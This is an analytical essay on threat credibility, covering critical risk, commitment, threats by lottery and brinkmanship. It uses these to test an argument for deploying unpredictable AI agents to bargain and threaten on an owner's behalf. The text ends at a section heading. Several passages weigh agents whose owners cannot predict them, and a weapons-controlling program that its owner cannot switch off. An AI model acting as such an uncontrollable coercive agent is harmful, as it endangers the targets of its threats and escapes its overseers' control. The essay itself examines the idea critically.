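# Madman theory, threats that leave something to chance, and the case for unpredictable AI agents

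## Why some threats are not believed, and what "unpredictable" can mean

Madman theory is the claim that a leader can win concessions by seeming irrational, because opponents may then believe threats that no sensible leader would carry out. It belongs to American work on coercion from the late 1950s, when strategists had to explain how a country could usefully threaten a nuclear war that would ruin it too. The two most relevant here are Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg. Schelling was an economist who won a Nobel prize in 2005. Ellsberg worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, and is better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War. Around 1960 both argued that a threat too self-destructive to carry out deliberately can still work if the threatener may lose control of events, or may not be sane.

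That argument might now also apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and take actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. Such agents could bargain or issue threats for firms and governments. If an uncertain temper or incomplete control over events helps a person make threats, an agent whose actions are hard to predict might help its owner in the same way. Whether it would depends on what makes a threat believable and on what "unpredictable" means, since people use the word in at least five different senses.

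### Threats and the cost of carrying them out

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev gives the usual definitions in his lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014). A threat is a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes. Deterrence uses threats to stop an action, and compellence uses them to bring one about. In practice they differ mostly in timing. A deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely, as American troops did in Western Europe during the Cold War, but a compellent threat needs a deadline because otherwise the target can stall. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations told the Soviets that he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. Slantchev considers this bad strategy because the Soviets could have used the time to finish installing their missiles.

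If a threat works, the threatener has to do nothing more, but if it fails, the threatener must either carry out a punishment that hurts it too or back down in public. The target knows this in advance, so it may doubt the threat. A threat is credible when its target believes it is likely enough to be carried out, and some threats are credible without any effort. In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff*, Schelling very tentatively placed the line between these threats and others at the national border. Nobody doubts that a country will fight for its homeland, but it has to work to persuade others that it will fight for anything abroad.

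Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise to spare him when he complies. The target must therefore believe the promise as well as the threat, and its confidence in the promise is called assurance. If the target expects to be struck whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to comply.

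### A game of chicken

The game of chicken is the standard model for these situations. Two drivers head straight for each other on a narrow road. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither swerves. The numbers below show how good or bad each outcome is for each driver, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

| | Second driver gives way | Second driver holds |
|---|---|---|
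| First driver gives way | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| First driver holds | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Now suppose the first driver, the threatener, demands that the second, the target, give way. If the target gives way, it loses 10 and the threatener gains 10. If the target holds, the threatener can either carry out the threat, in which case each side loses 100, or back down and lose only 10. A sane threatener in full control of the car backs down. The target can predict this, so it holds and the threat fails.

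The result is frustrating for the threatener because the threat would have worked if the target had believed it. A target that is certain of a collision prefers −10 to −100, and a much lower probability of collision would also be enough to make it yield.

### The critical risk

Let *p* be the probability, in the target's eyes, that the threatener will carry out the threat. A target that holds loses 100 with probability *p* and gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected payoff is

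−100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 10 − 110*p*.

Giving way yields −10 for certain. The target therefore does at least as well to concede when −10 ≥ 10 − 110*p*, which means when *p* ≥ 20/110, or about 18%. This threshold is the critical risk: the chance of disaster above which a party does better to concede than to hold out. In general it equals (*W* − *C*)/(*W* − *D*), where *W* is the target's payoff from resisting successfully, *C* its payoff from conceding and *D* its payoff from disaster. (If both drivers chose at the same moment, giving way would sometimes cost nothing, because the other might give way too, and the threshold would drop to 10%. The figure of 18% fits a demand already on the table, which the target can meet only by losing 10.)

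Credit for the idea belongs to Ellsberg, who gave a series of public lectures called "The Art of Coercion" in Boston in March 1959. The mathematician Bill Casselman went back to the lecture notes and reports in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* (2024) that the critical risk appears throughout the series, with the details in the fourth lecture. In one of Ellsberg's cases, a real hold-up in New York, a woman passed a bank teller a note that threatened him with a glass of acid, and he handed over $3,420. To illustrate the teller's position, Casselman assigns no loss if he resists and she does nothing, a loss of 20 if he pays, and a loss of 100 if she throws the acid. The same formula gives a critical risk of 20/100, or one in five.

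Ellsberg first used the term "critical risk" in print for a different decision. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960), a paper drawn from the third lecture, defined the Soviet critical risk as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. Ellsberg wanted this probability to be high, so that an ambiguous radar warning would not push anyone into war. A blackmailer makes the same type of calculation but wants the victim's critical risk to be low.

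The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the punishment. If conceding cost the target 50 instead of 10, the critical risk would rise from 18% to about 55%. Carter (2011), in *The GOP*, makes this point by retelling another of Ellsberg's bank robbery stories. A robber with a hand grenade asks for $5,000 and gets it, then notices more money in the till and demands the rest. The teller believed the threat enough to hand over the first sum, but not enough to hand over the rest, and refuses. If conceding still cost 10 but the disaster were ten times as bad, at −1,000, the critical risk would fall to about 2%. This is why so much of the theory is about nuclear threats, which may work even if the target only faintly believes them.

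The threatener's own losses do not appear in the formula. They matter only because the more a punishment would hurt the threatener, the less the target expects it, which lowers *p*. The decimals also suggest more precision than the estimates have. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of his lecture of 10 March 1959, stressed that the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art and not a matter of logic.

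### Commitment, or throwing away the steering wheel

Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, actually be so). The first two are forms of commitment, because they remove or penalise the threatener's option of backing down. The other two leave his options unchanged and rely on the victim's uncertainty.

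In the best-known example of commitment, from the game of chicken, one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in full view of the other, so that he can no longer swerve. The other driver's estimate of *p* rises to 100%, and he gives way because −10 is better than −100. Schelling similarly wrote that when real drivers contest a right of way, the threat consists in "losing the power to do otherwise".

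His own example was the sale of a house. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If he then paid even a dollar more, he would lose the bet and spend over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He has changed his own incentives, so he isn't lying or bluffing when he refuses to go higher, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

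Slantchev calculates the value of commitment in a crisis game of the chicken type, where winning is worth 1, submitting −1 and disaster −5. When neither side can commit and both move at once, each side escalates one time in five in the outcome Slantchev considers most reasonable. Disaster then follows 4% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is −0.2. A side that first makes it impossible for itself to retreat wins and gets 1. With the payoffs in the table above, the same reasoning gives a driver an expected payoff of −1 without commitment and 10 with it.

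A commitment works only if the other side sees it and believes it is irreversible, and it must be made before the other side commits itself. Schelling imagined two bargainers who send each other binding final offers by post. If the letters cross, both are stuck with incompatible positions and there is no deal. Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment lose 100 each. Many threats also cannot be made irreversible. A president who has promised to defend an ally, for example, can usually still change his mind. Uncertainty is attractive in such cases because a threatener who cannot raise *p* to 100% may still get it above 18%.

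### Five meanings of "unpredictable"

Schelling warned against placing decision-makers on a single scale from rational to irrational. Faulty calculation, inconsistent values, garbled messages and haphazard decisions are distinct defects that have different consequences. Different kinds of unpredictability need to be distinguished in the same way.

One meaning of "unpredictable" is that a player hides a choice in a contest of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Schelling (1959) writes in *Randomization of threats and promises* that players in such games randomize to stop the adversary from anticipating their moves. Casselman gives the example of a shipper with a $400,000 cargo and two aircraft, one better protected than the other, and an enemy who will attack only one of them. If the cargo always goes in the safer aircraft, the enemy attacks that one and the expected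 loss is $100,000. If the shipper puts it in the weaker aircraft 17 times in 60, at random, the expected loss falls to about $77,000 whichever aircraft the enemy picks. Poker players bluff for the same reason. But this kind of unpredictability doesn't help a threatener, who needs the target to understand what will happen if it resists.

A lottery with stated odds is nearly the reverse. The threatener announces that resistance will bring, say, a 20% chance of punishment, and a draw decides whether the punishment happens. The target knows *p* exactly and sees that it exceeds the critical risk. Only the result of the draw is unknown. But something must enforce that result, because if the draw calls for punishment, a sane threatener would still rather back down and lose 10 than punish and lose 100.

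Another kind of unpredictability comes from a shared hazard that nobody fully controls. When two states in a crisis put their forces on alert, the danger of war rises for both, although neither has decided to fight. Ellsberg's 1960 paper named some ways war could start without a deliberate choice, including impulsive or erratic behaviour, poor coordination and unauthorised acts by subordinates. Brinkmanship is the practice of raising such a hazard step by step until one side gives way, and *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) analyses the Cuban missile crisis in these terms. Because the threatener does not have to choose the disaster, it matters much less whether he would be willing to choose it.

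A target may also be unsure about the threatener's character. Nothing is left to chance in this case. The threatener either would or would not prefer a collision to a retreat, and the target does not know which. Schelling gave the example of a man who knocks at a door and says that he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. In the game above, a target that sees one chance in five that the threatener would prefer a collision should concede, even if the threatener is in fact calm. The madman strategy is to deliberately cultivate a reputation for being someone who would prefer a collision.

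Finally, "unpredictable" can describe a system that its own owner cannot predict. Schelling counted the rationality of one's agents and partners as part of one's own rationality, so a party that hands its decisions to an erratic agent becomes erratic itself for the purposes of bargaining. An AI agent might be such an agent. But an owner who cannot foresee what the agent will do does not know what *p* is, and cannot be sure that the agent will spare a target that complies. By contrast, a threatener who runs a lottery can set the odds just above the critical risk, and a man who feigns madness knows that he is feigning.

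Throwing out the steering wheel differs from all five. It works by making the driver completely predictable, and it would fail if the other driver thought the car might still turn. A device that retaliates by a fixed rule, like the doomsday machine of Cold War fiction, may be alarming, but it is predictable in the same way. Its usefulness is therefore evidence for commitment, not for unpredictable agents.

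### The argument for unpredictable AI agents

A defender of unpredictable AI agents could take most of the argument from Schelling and Ellsberg, though neither wrote about AI agents in these works. The argument has four premises, and each could fail for a different reason.

1. Some useful threats are not credible when they come from a sane party in control of its own actions. This is false if commitment, reputation or smaller and cheaper threats can do everything that such threats would do.
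2. Chance, or doubt about the threatener's sanity, makes those threats credible. This is false if targets do not come to believe in the punishment strongly enough to pass their critical risk, or if they stop believing that compliance will save them.
3. The gain outweighs the added risk. This is false if the disasters that follow when targets hold out cost more than the concessions are worth, including when both sides adopt the method.
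4. Machines supply the chance or the doubt better than people do. This is false if opponents can learn to predict the machine or do not believe in its unpredictability, or if human leaders and organisations already supply as much uncertainty at less danger.

If all four hold, a party to a negotiation or a deterrent relationship has good reason to use AI agents whose behavior is hard to predict.

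## Threats carried out by lottery at stated odds

A threat carried out by lottery at announced odds is the easiest kind of chance-based threat to analyse. Schelling worked out the idea in RAND paper P-1716, dated 5 June 1959, which became chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Game theorists had already written a great deal about random choice, but mostly about mixed strategies, the random moves that a player hides from its opponent in pure conflict. Schelling pointed out that when the two sides share some interests, a player often wants the other to anticipate its conduct correctly. A government in a limited war might make clear which limits it will observe and still vary its air sorties at random within them. Someone who threatens by lottery should publish the odds, because a target that underestimates them may defy a threat it would otherwise have heeded.

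Adding chance to a threat makes a large punishment smaller. A man who holds a grenade but would have preferred tear gas can threaten to set it off with a stated probability. Schelling noticed that the reason for doing this is less obvious with threats than with promises. If an unnecessarily large promise works, the person who made it has to give more than was needed, but a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, however large it is. The case for a smaller threat therefore rests mainly on the possibility that the threat will fail.

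### What a failed threat costs

A target may defy a threat even though it would do better to concede. Perhaps the message never reached it, or it had already bound itself, or it is unable to comply. Suppose that in the game of chicken described earlier this happens 5% of the time. A threatener who punishes every defiance then expects

0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5.

Now suppose the threatener announces a 20% chance of punishment and gives way the rest of the time. A defiance costs it 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × (−10) = −28 on average, so the threat is worth

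0.05 × (−28) + 0.95 × 10 = 8.1.

The lottery is worth nearly twice as much to the threatener as a threat certain to be carried out, and it still deters because 20% exceeds the target's critical risk of 18%. More generally, if *m* is the chance that the target defies by mistake and *p* is the announced odds, the threatener's expected value is 10 − 20*m* − 90*mp*. Lower odds are always better for the threatener, as long as they stay above the critical risk.

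When mistakes are more frequent, the lottery can be worth using even though the certain threat is not. Making no threat means giving way and losing 10. The certain threat does better than that only if mistakes happen less than 18% of the time, while the 20% lottery does better as long as they happen less than 53% of the time.

Lowering the odds to just above 18% would still be reckless, because the critical risk is only an estimate. If the target's true threshold is 25%, it will hold out every time and the threatener will average −28. Announcing 40% instead of 20% protects against such an error and lowers the value of a successful policy only from 8.1 to 7.2. Schelling's calculation also assumes that the odds don't affect how often the threat fails. He compared this to a world with two types of burglar, those who steal for money and can all be deterred, and those who steal for fun and cannot.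 If burglars' thresholds vary more smoothly, higher odds deter more of them, which is another reason to leave a margin above the estimate.

Schelling gave a second reason to scale a threat down. A watchdog that is keener to bite trespassers may also be keener to bite innocent passers-by. Suppose a threat that is certain to be carried out after defiance also has a 10% chance of being carried out by accident against a target that would have complied. If compliance without an accident is worth 10 to the threatener and an accident is worth −100, then, ignoring mistaken defiance, the expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1. If a lottery reduces the chance of punishment after defiance to 20%, and the chance of an accident falls in proportion, to 2%, the expected payoff rises to 7.8. Fewer accidents also strengthen the assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies.

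In Schelling's model, a one-in-five chance of a punishment is equivalent to a guaranteed punishment one-fifth as large. A firm that can threaten a financial penalty of any size therefore has little need for a lottery. Lotteries are useful when the only punishment available is large and cannot be divided, such as a war or the collapse of a deal.

### Refusing an unfair offer at random

Economists use the ultimatum game to study how deals collapse. One player proposes how to split a sum, the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A proposer who knows the responder will accept anything will offer very little. But if the responder refuses everything below an even split, they get nothing whenever the two sides disagree slightly about what is fair.

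In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a middle course, in which an agent accepts a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each 8. The agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, because accepting would reward the other side for a skewed idea of fairness. It can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11.

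In *Ultimatum Game* (2016), Yudkowsky turned this principle into a lottery. Two players split 10 units, and the responder considers 5 fair. It accepts any offer of 5 or more, and accepts a lower offer *q* with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. If the proposer proposes to keep 6 and offer 4, the responder accepts about 83% of the time. The proposer then expects slightly less than the 5 it would get from an even split. The responder expects about 3.3, whereas it would get nothing by refusing outright.

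The arithmetic is the same as for a threat. A proposer who gives up a certain 5 to try for 6 has a critical risk of (6 − 5)/(6 − 0), or one in six, and the responder refuses slightly more often than that. Yudkowsky compares the rule with acceptance rates from experiments on people, who are much harsher:

| Offer to responder | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer then expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer then expects |
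|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 20% | 1.80 |

The human figures are averages over many people, so they don't show that any one person refuses at random. Some people may always refuse an offer of 3 and others may always accept it.

Mikhail Samin extended the rule to threats in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). The target gives in most of the time, but holds often enough that the threatener can expect no gain from threatening. In the game of chicken, the two drivers could fairly toss a coin to decide who gives way, which gives each an expected payoff of 0. A target facing certain punishment would have to hold about 9% of the time to reduce the threatener's expected payoff to 0. Against the 20% lottery, it would have to hold about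 26% of the time, but holding would hurt it far less, with an average loss of 12, compared with 10 for conceding. The low odds that reduce the threatener's expected loss from a lottery therefore also reduce the target's expected loss from holding to discourage future threats.

Whether rational agents would settle on such a rule is an open question. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had derived it from a formal theory of choice. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises his earlier principle, but it takes each player's idea of fairness as given. Readers of Samin's post raised two further difficulties. First, a proposer who can try again after a refusal might open by demanding 9. If the responder agrees half the time and the proposer otherwise falls back on an even split, the proposer expects 7. The responder could refuse all later offers, but it would then miss good deals when the proposer had honestly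 changed its mind. Second, the threatener can also commit to a policy, and may decide to threaten whatever the target's rule is, for the same reason that the target decided to resist. I find no answer to this in the rule, which sets how often to hold firm but doesn't explain why the threatener should be the one to adapt.

### Who would hold the draw?

So far the threatener has always held the draw and accepted the result. But a sane threatener would not carry out the punishment even if the draw selected it, and it has reason to back out before drawing. Once defied, it loses 10 if it gives way but 28 on average if it goes through with the draw. A target that foresees this will treat the announced 20% chance of punishment as zero.

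Dixit and colleagues write that the threatener must arrange in advance to lose control over whether the punishment happens, while keeping control of its probability. A lottery cannot do this by itself, because it makes a commitment easier to keep but does not create one.

A threatener may find it easier to commit to a lottery than to a certain punishment. Suppose it puts up a forfeit that it loses if it backs down. Without the forfeit, it would lose 100 by punishing and 10 by backing down, so the forfeit must exceed 90 to make it carry out a certain punishment. If the chance of punishment is one in five, a forfeit of just over 18 is enough to make it start the lottery, provided the draw and the punishment are a single act that nobody can interrupt. If the threatener can see the result before deciding whether to punish, the forfeit must again exceed 90.

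People have difficulty offering such an arrangement credibly. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee at a financial technology company describes giving his boss a schedule of odds before his annual review. He would certainly stay if he got the top rating, stay with 90% probability if he got an average one, and stay with 50% probability if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He offered to use a random number generator with a seed fixed in advance, but his boss thought this unnecessary. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss did not watch the roll, and an employee who never meant to leave would have acted the same way.

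A program could routinely let the target check that the lottery was run at the stated odds. Before the target decides, the program picks a long secret random number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that lets anyone verify the number later but does not reveal it. The target then adds a number of its own. If the target defies the threat, the program reveals its secret, adds the two numbers, and punishes if the last two digits of the sum are below 20, a 20 percent chance. Neither side could steer the result, because the program fixed its number before seeing the target's and the target chose without knowing the program's. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a more demanding version for sales, in which a seller proves that a coin toss followed its stated rule even though the odds depend on a price that stays secret.

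The threatener does better if the target must decide before the lottery is drawn. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) distinguishes committing to a lottery from using a lottery to choose a commitment, because in the second case the other player sees the result before acting. If the threatener drew first and showed the result, the target would concede in the 20% of cases where punishment was certain and hold out in the other 80%. The threatener's expected payoff would be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6, compared with 10 if the target had to decide before the draw.

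A state can prove that it drew the lottery honestly without proving that it will carry out the punishment. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) models players who publicly commit to lotteries over payments, where the other side sees the odds but not the draw. In the model, the lottery is part of an enforceable contract, and someone verifies the result afterwards. That is plausible for money held in escrow. Enforcing a military threat this way would require a program that controls the weapons and that its owner cannot switch off.

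### A predictable policy with an uncertain outcome

An agent built this way is predictable in the way that matters to its target, because anyone who reads its program knows everything except the result of the draw. Inspection therefore makes the threat stronger. Yudkowsky's 2013 post likewise assumes that agents can read each other's source code, whereas people cannot inspect one another this way.

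Current language models do not provide such a lottery on their own. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie*, had models play both roles in the ultimatum game with different stakes and with human or AI opponents. Their behaviour varied, but it was predictable given the stakes and the type of opponent. BFI's research brief on the study, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (2026), reports that some responders accepted minimal amounts while others rejected low offers as people do. An owner who wanted a one-in-six chance of refusal would do better to have a separate program make the draw than to rely on the model's own variation to produce that rate.

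One commenter on Samin's post objected that nuclear powers don't roll dice and need only keep their opponents guessing. Guessing may be enough to deter, but the target then forms its own estimate of *p*, and nothing keeps that estimate above 18%. The lottery therefore supports only a narrow form of the fourth premise of the argument for unpredictable agents, namely that a program can run and prove a random draw better than a person can. It doesn't support agents whose owners don't know the odds, because the gain from 4.5 to 8.1 depends on choosing the odds and making the target believe them.

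## Threats that leave something to chance

A threatener who announces a lottery still needs a way to commit to the result. In chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling avoided this problem by replacing the lottery with a risk that both sides share. The threatener does something that might lead to war by accident, and keeps doing it until the other side gives way. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, because the final decision is not fully under the threatener's control.

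Schelling listed several sources of this chance, including accidents, third parties, flaws in decision-making and processes that nobody entirely understands. In his main example, Soviet pressure on another country leads American forces to go on alert, and a false alarm or a panicking officer could then start a war. Soviet leaders might be sure that the United States would never deliberately start a nuclear war in response to a small provocation, and still worry about setting one off.

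A threat that leaves something to chance can exist without anyone intending it, since governments alert their forces in a crisis to protect themselves. It also stays credible after the other side defies it. A leader who promises war and then does nothing loses credibility. But if Soviet leaders provoked a crisis and no war followed, they had little reason to lower their estimate of the danger, just as someone who survives one turn at Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe.

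Schelling thought the common advice to "keep the enemy guessing" was often mistaken. If a government says that it may or may not retaliate, the enemy can guess that the government would rather not. To create real doubt, it has to involve its troops so deeply that it cannot be sure of avoiding a fight. To raise the risk further, it has to do things that leave everyone less confident of controlling the conflict, such as sending more troops, introducing a new weapon or taking on a headstrong ally. It cannot simply announce that it was 2% ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7% ready today.

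### From the trip wire to the roulette wheel

Schelling applied the same reasoning to the American troops in Europe. Strategists often described them as a trip wire, which would either set off a nuclear war when the enemy crossed it or fail completely. Schelling instead imagined a series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of war would rise as the enemy moved from one to the next. A small force could then deter an attack even if it expected to lose, because fighting it would carry some risk of a much larger war. He believed the 1958 landing of American troops in Lebanon succeeded because of the risk it created.

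Chance is even more useful for compellence, where the threatener usually has to start the punishment and continue it until the target acts. Starting a certain disaster would be senseless, but the threatener can start a small risk of one. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the other has a reason to row.

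Schelling's ideal device was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a known probability of setting off total war, until the Soviet Union complies. The owner cannot stop it. The Soviet Union therefore gains nothing by waiting for the owner to lose his nerve, and should comply at once.

Even then, the box may go off before the target has had time to comply, so the owner should keep the risk small. The arithmetic is the same as for accidental punishment. If the target decides to comply immediately but needs a day to do so, the owner's expected payoff is 6.7 when the daily risk is 3%. When the daily risk is 10%, it is −1, because the expected harm outweighs the expected gain from the concession.

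Such a box is rarely available in a real crisis. Usually the threatener can stop, and the target may hold out in the hope that he will. Schelling accepted that a risky action then leads to a war of nerves that either side may win. This is still an improvement for a country that would otherwise lose by default. He added that the tactic may be safer when the mechanism is more automatic, because the enemy then has less reason to prolong the danger to test the threatener's intentions.

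### Two climbers on a rope

The best-known picture of a war of nerves comes from Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966). Two climbers are roped together at the edge of a cliff, and each wants the other to give in. If one threatens to jump, the other won't believe him, because both would die. But he can dance near the edge. As the psychologist David Barash explains in his critical retelling, *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* (2020), a gust of wind or a loss of balance might then send both climbers over, even though neither would jump on purpose.

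Schelling's brink is a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than a sharp cliff edge where a climber could stand safely, look down and decide whether to jump. Neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell exactly how much more dangerous the next step will be, and a climber may slip however hard he tries to save himself.

Both climbers can move down the slope, so the contest becomes a competition in risk-taking. A side's resolve here is its critical risk. The side with less resolve should drop out first, even if it has the stronger army. Schelling considered "buzzing", in which a fighter plane flies dangerously close to another aircraft, the purest real example from international affairs.

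### Is it worth holding out for one more round?

Suppose each round of a crisis carries a 3% chance of disaster, and that this danger comes before the other side can give way, as it does with the black box. A side can concede now and lose 10. Or it can hold out for one more round, and concede at the end of it if the other side has not. Let *q* be the probability that the other side concedes in that round. The expected payoff from holding out is

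0.03 × (−100) + 0.97 × [10*q* − 10(1 − *q*)] = 19.4*q* − 12.7.

This is better than −10 only if *q* is greater than 2.7/19.4, or about 14%. (If the other side could concede in time to avoid that round's danger, the figure would be about 12%.)

A further round is worth it only if the other side's chance of conceding exceeds 4.5*h*/(1 − *h*), where *h* is the risk per round. At a 5% risk, this threshold is about 24%. It reaches 100% at a risk of about 18%, which is the critical risk in the original game of chicken. Above that level, a further round isn't worth it even if the other side is certain to give way at the end.

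A side deciding whether to hold out should ignore the risk it has already survived. After nine rounds the choice is the same as it was at the start, and a side that still sees more than a 14% chance of a concession should hold out again. Yet over ten rounds the risk of disaster comes to 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Either side should have conceded at the start rather than run that risk, even for a guaranteed victory at the end. Even seven rounds would have been too many, because they bring the total risk to 19%.

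Holding out each time can still be rational, because most crises of this kind would end sooner. If the other side has a 14% chance of conceding in each round, a side that never gives way faces a total risk of disaster of about 18%, which equals its critical risk. Only about one such crisis in six would last more than ten rounds.

The larger danger is misjudging *q*. Suppose one side believes the other has a 15% chance of conceding in each round, but the true chance is 5%. If it keeps holding out because of that belief, its total risk of disaster is about 38%. Each round without a concession is some evidence that the estimate was too high, so a sensible player should lower it as the crisis goes on.

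### Why the more resolved side can lose

If both sides knew each other's resolve, the less resolved side would see that it was going to drop out first and would concede before running any risk. So the usual explanation for a prolonged crisis is that neither side knows how much risk the other will bear.

The political scientist Robert Powell built this uncertainty into a series of models. Powell (1988) treated a brinkmanship crisis as a sequence of bargaining moves in which each state is unsure of its opponent's resolve. An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each state, such that neither state could do better by changing only its own plan, given what it believes about its opponent. Each state revises that belief as it watches the opponent hold out.

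A simplified example shows how beliefs can decide the outcome. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to be firm or soft. A firm opponent never concedes, while a soft one has less at stake and a 40% chance of conceding in each round. A side that loses 10 by conceding needs at least a 14% chance that the opponent will concede to hold out. A side with more at stake, which loses 20 by conceding, needs only about an 8% chance.

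| Round | Chance the opponent is soft | Chance it concedes this round | Side that loses 10 | Side that loses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | holds | holds |
| 2 | 38% | 15% | holds | holds |
| 3 | 26% | 11% | concedes | holds |
| 4 | 18% | 7% | – | concedes |

Each time the opponent fails to concede, it looks more likely to be firm. The side that loses 10 gives up after two rounds, but 36% of soft opponents last that long, so it sometimes concedes to an opponent with less resolve than its own. The side with more at stake waits a round longer, which reduces the figure to 22%. More resolve therefore improves a side's chances but doesn't guarantee victory. A full equilibrium model would derive the 40% chance that a soft opponent concedes in each round, rather than assume it, because the soft opponent would also be choosing how long to bluff.

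In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott write that Powell's 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* treats risk as a result of being in a crisis, and that this risk grows as the crisis continues. They object that leaders also choose actions that create risk. For example, a fighter may fly close to another plane because a leader approved the tactic.

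In these simple models, the balance of military power hardly matters, because the contest is about who will tolerate more danger. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off that leaders have faced in some real crises: using more force improves a state's position but also raises the risk of nuclear war. In his model, a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A plausible reason is that the challenger expects to find the danger intolerable first, and so has less to gain by raising it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) also models states that fight a conventional war over an asset, knowing that it could accidentally escalate into a nuclear exchange.

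If force and risk rise together, a state may do better to look for force that carries little risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening to achieve a limited success with conventional forces, provided it has a military option that would work without reaching the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Conventional forces are valuable here because they probably won't set off something worse, though some strategists value them in a crisis for that very risk. A state with such an option has less need of threats that only chance can make credible, which counts against the first premise of the argument for unpredictable agents.

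### Chosen and unseen dangers in the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example of brinkmanship, but many of its dangers did not come from anyone's strategy. President Kennedy chose to place a naval quarantine around Cuba, which pressured the Soviet Union by creating a risk that ships would exchange fire. He also openly threatened that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, as Schelling recalls in a passage that Isegoria reprints.

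Other events surprised the leaders on both sides. As Pauly and McDermott recount, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 got lost and strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles, as standard alert procedures required. American crews had also hastily turned warning radars to face south, and these produced false reports of missiles.

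The Soviet submarine B-59 was perhaps the most dangerous case. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain, who had lost contact with Moscow, wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

| Danger | How it arose | Did the other side's leaders know at the time? |
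|---|---|---|
| Naval quarantine | Kennedy chose it | Yes |
| Promise of full retaliation | Kennedy chose it | Yes |
| U-2 shot down over Cuba | Soviet forces acted without Moscow's permission | Yes |
| U-2 in Soviet airspace | The pilot lost his way | Yes |
| Nuclear missiles on the American fighters | Standard alert procedures | Probably not |
| False missile warnings | Hastily arranged American radars | Probably not |
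| Nuclear torpedo on B-59 | The Soviet navy had armed it before it sailed | No |

A danger can make a leader more willing to concede only if he knows about it or at least suspects it. The stray U-2 may have had this effect, although nobody had planned the flight. In his 28 October letter accepting the removal of the missiles, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained that his forces could have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The torpedo on B-59 could not influence Kennedy this way because he did not know it existed.

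In the round-by-round example, if the risk of disaster rises from 3% to 5% per round and both sides know it, each will hold out only if it sees at least a 24% chance that the other will concede, up from 14%, so the crisis should end sooner. If neither knows, the threshold stays at 14% and the crisis lasts as long as before. Over ten rounds, the true risk of disaster is then 40%, but both sides believe it is 26%.

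Leaders can allow for hidden dangers without knowing exactly what they are. Schelling suggested that Soviet and Chinese leaders may have held back over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, because they knew that neither side fully understood how small wars grow into big ones. But leaders can also greatly underestimate such dangers, and they could do the same with an AI agent whose faults they had never heard of. Those faults would make a crisis more dangerous without giving the agent's owner any leverage.

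In Pauly and McDermott's reading, Khrushchev gave way because he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. That fits the theory, but Kennedy made concessions too. He pledged not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders saw the danger and felt pressure from it, so the outcome is better evidence that shared risk produces a settlement than victory for the side that raised it.

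### Someone still has to choose

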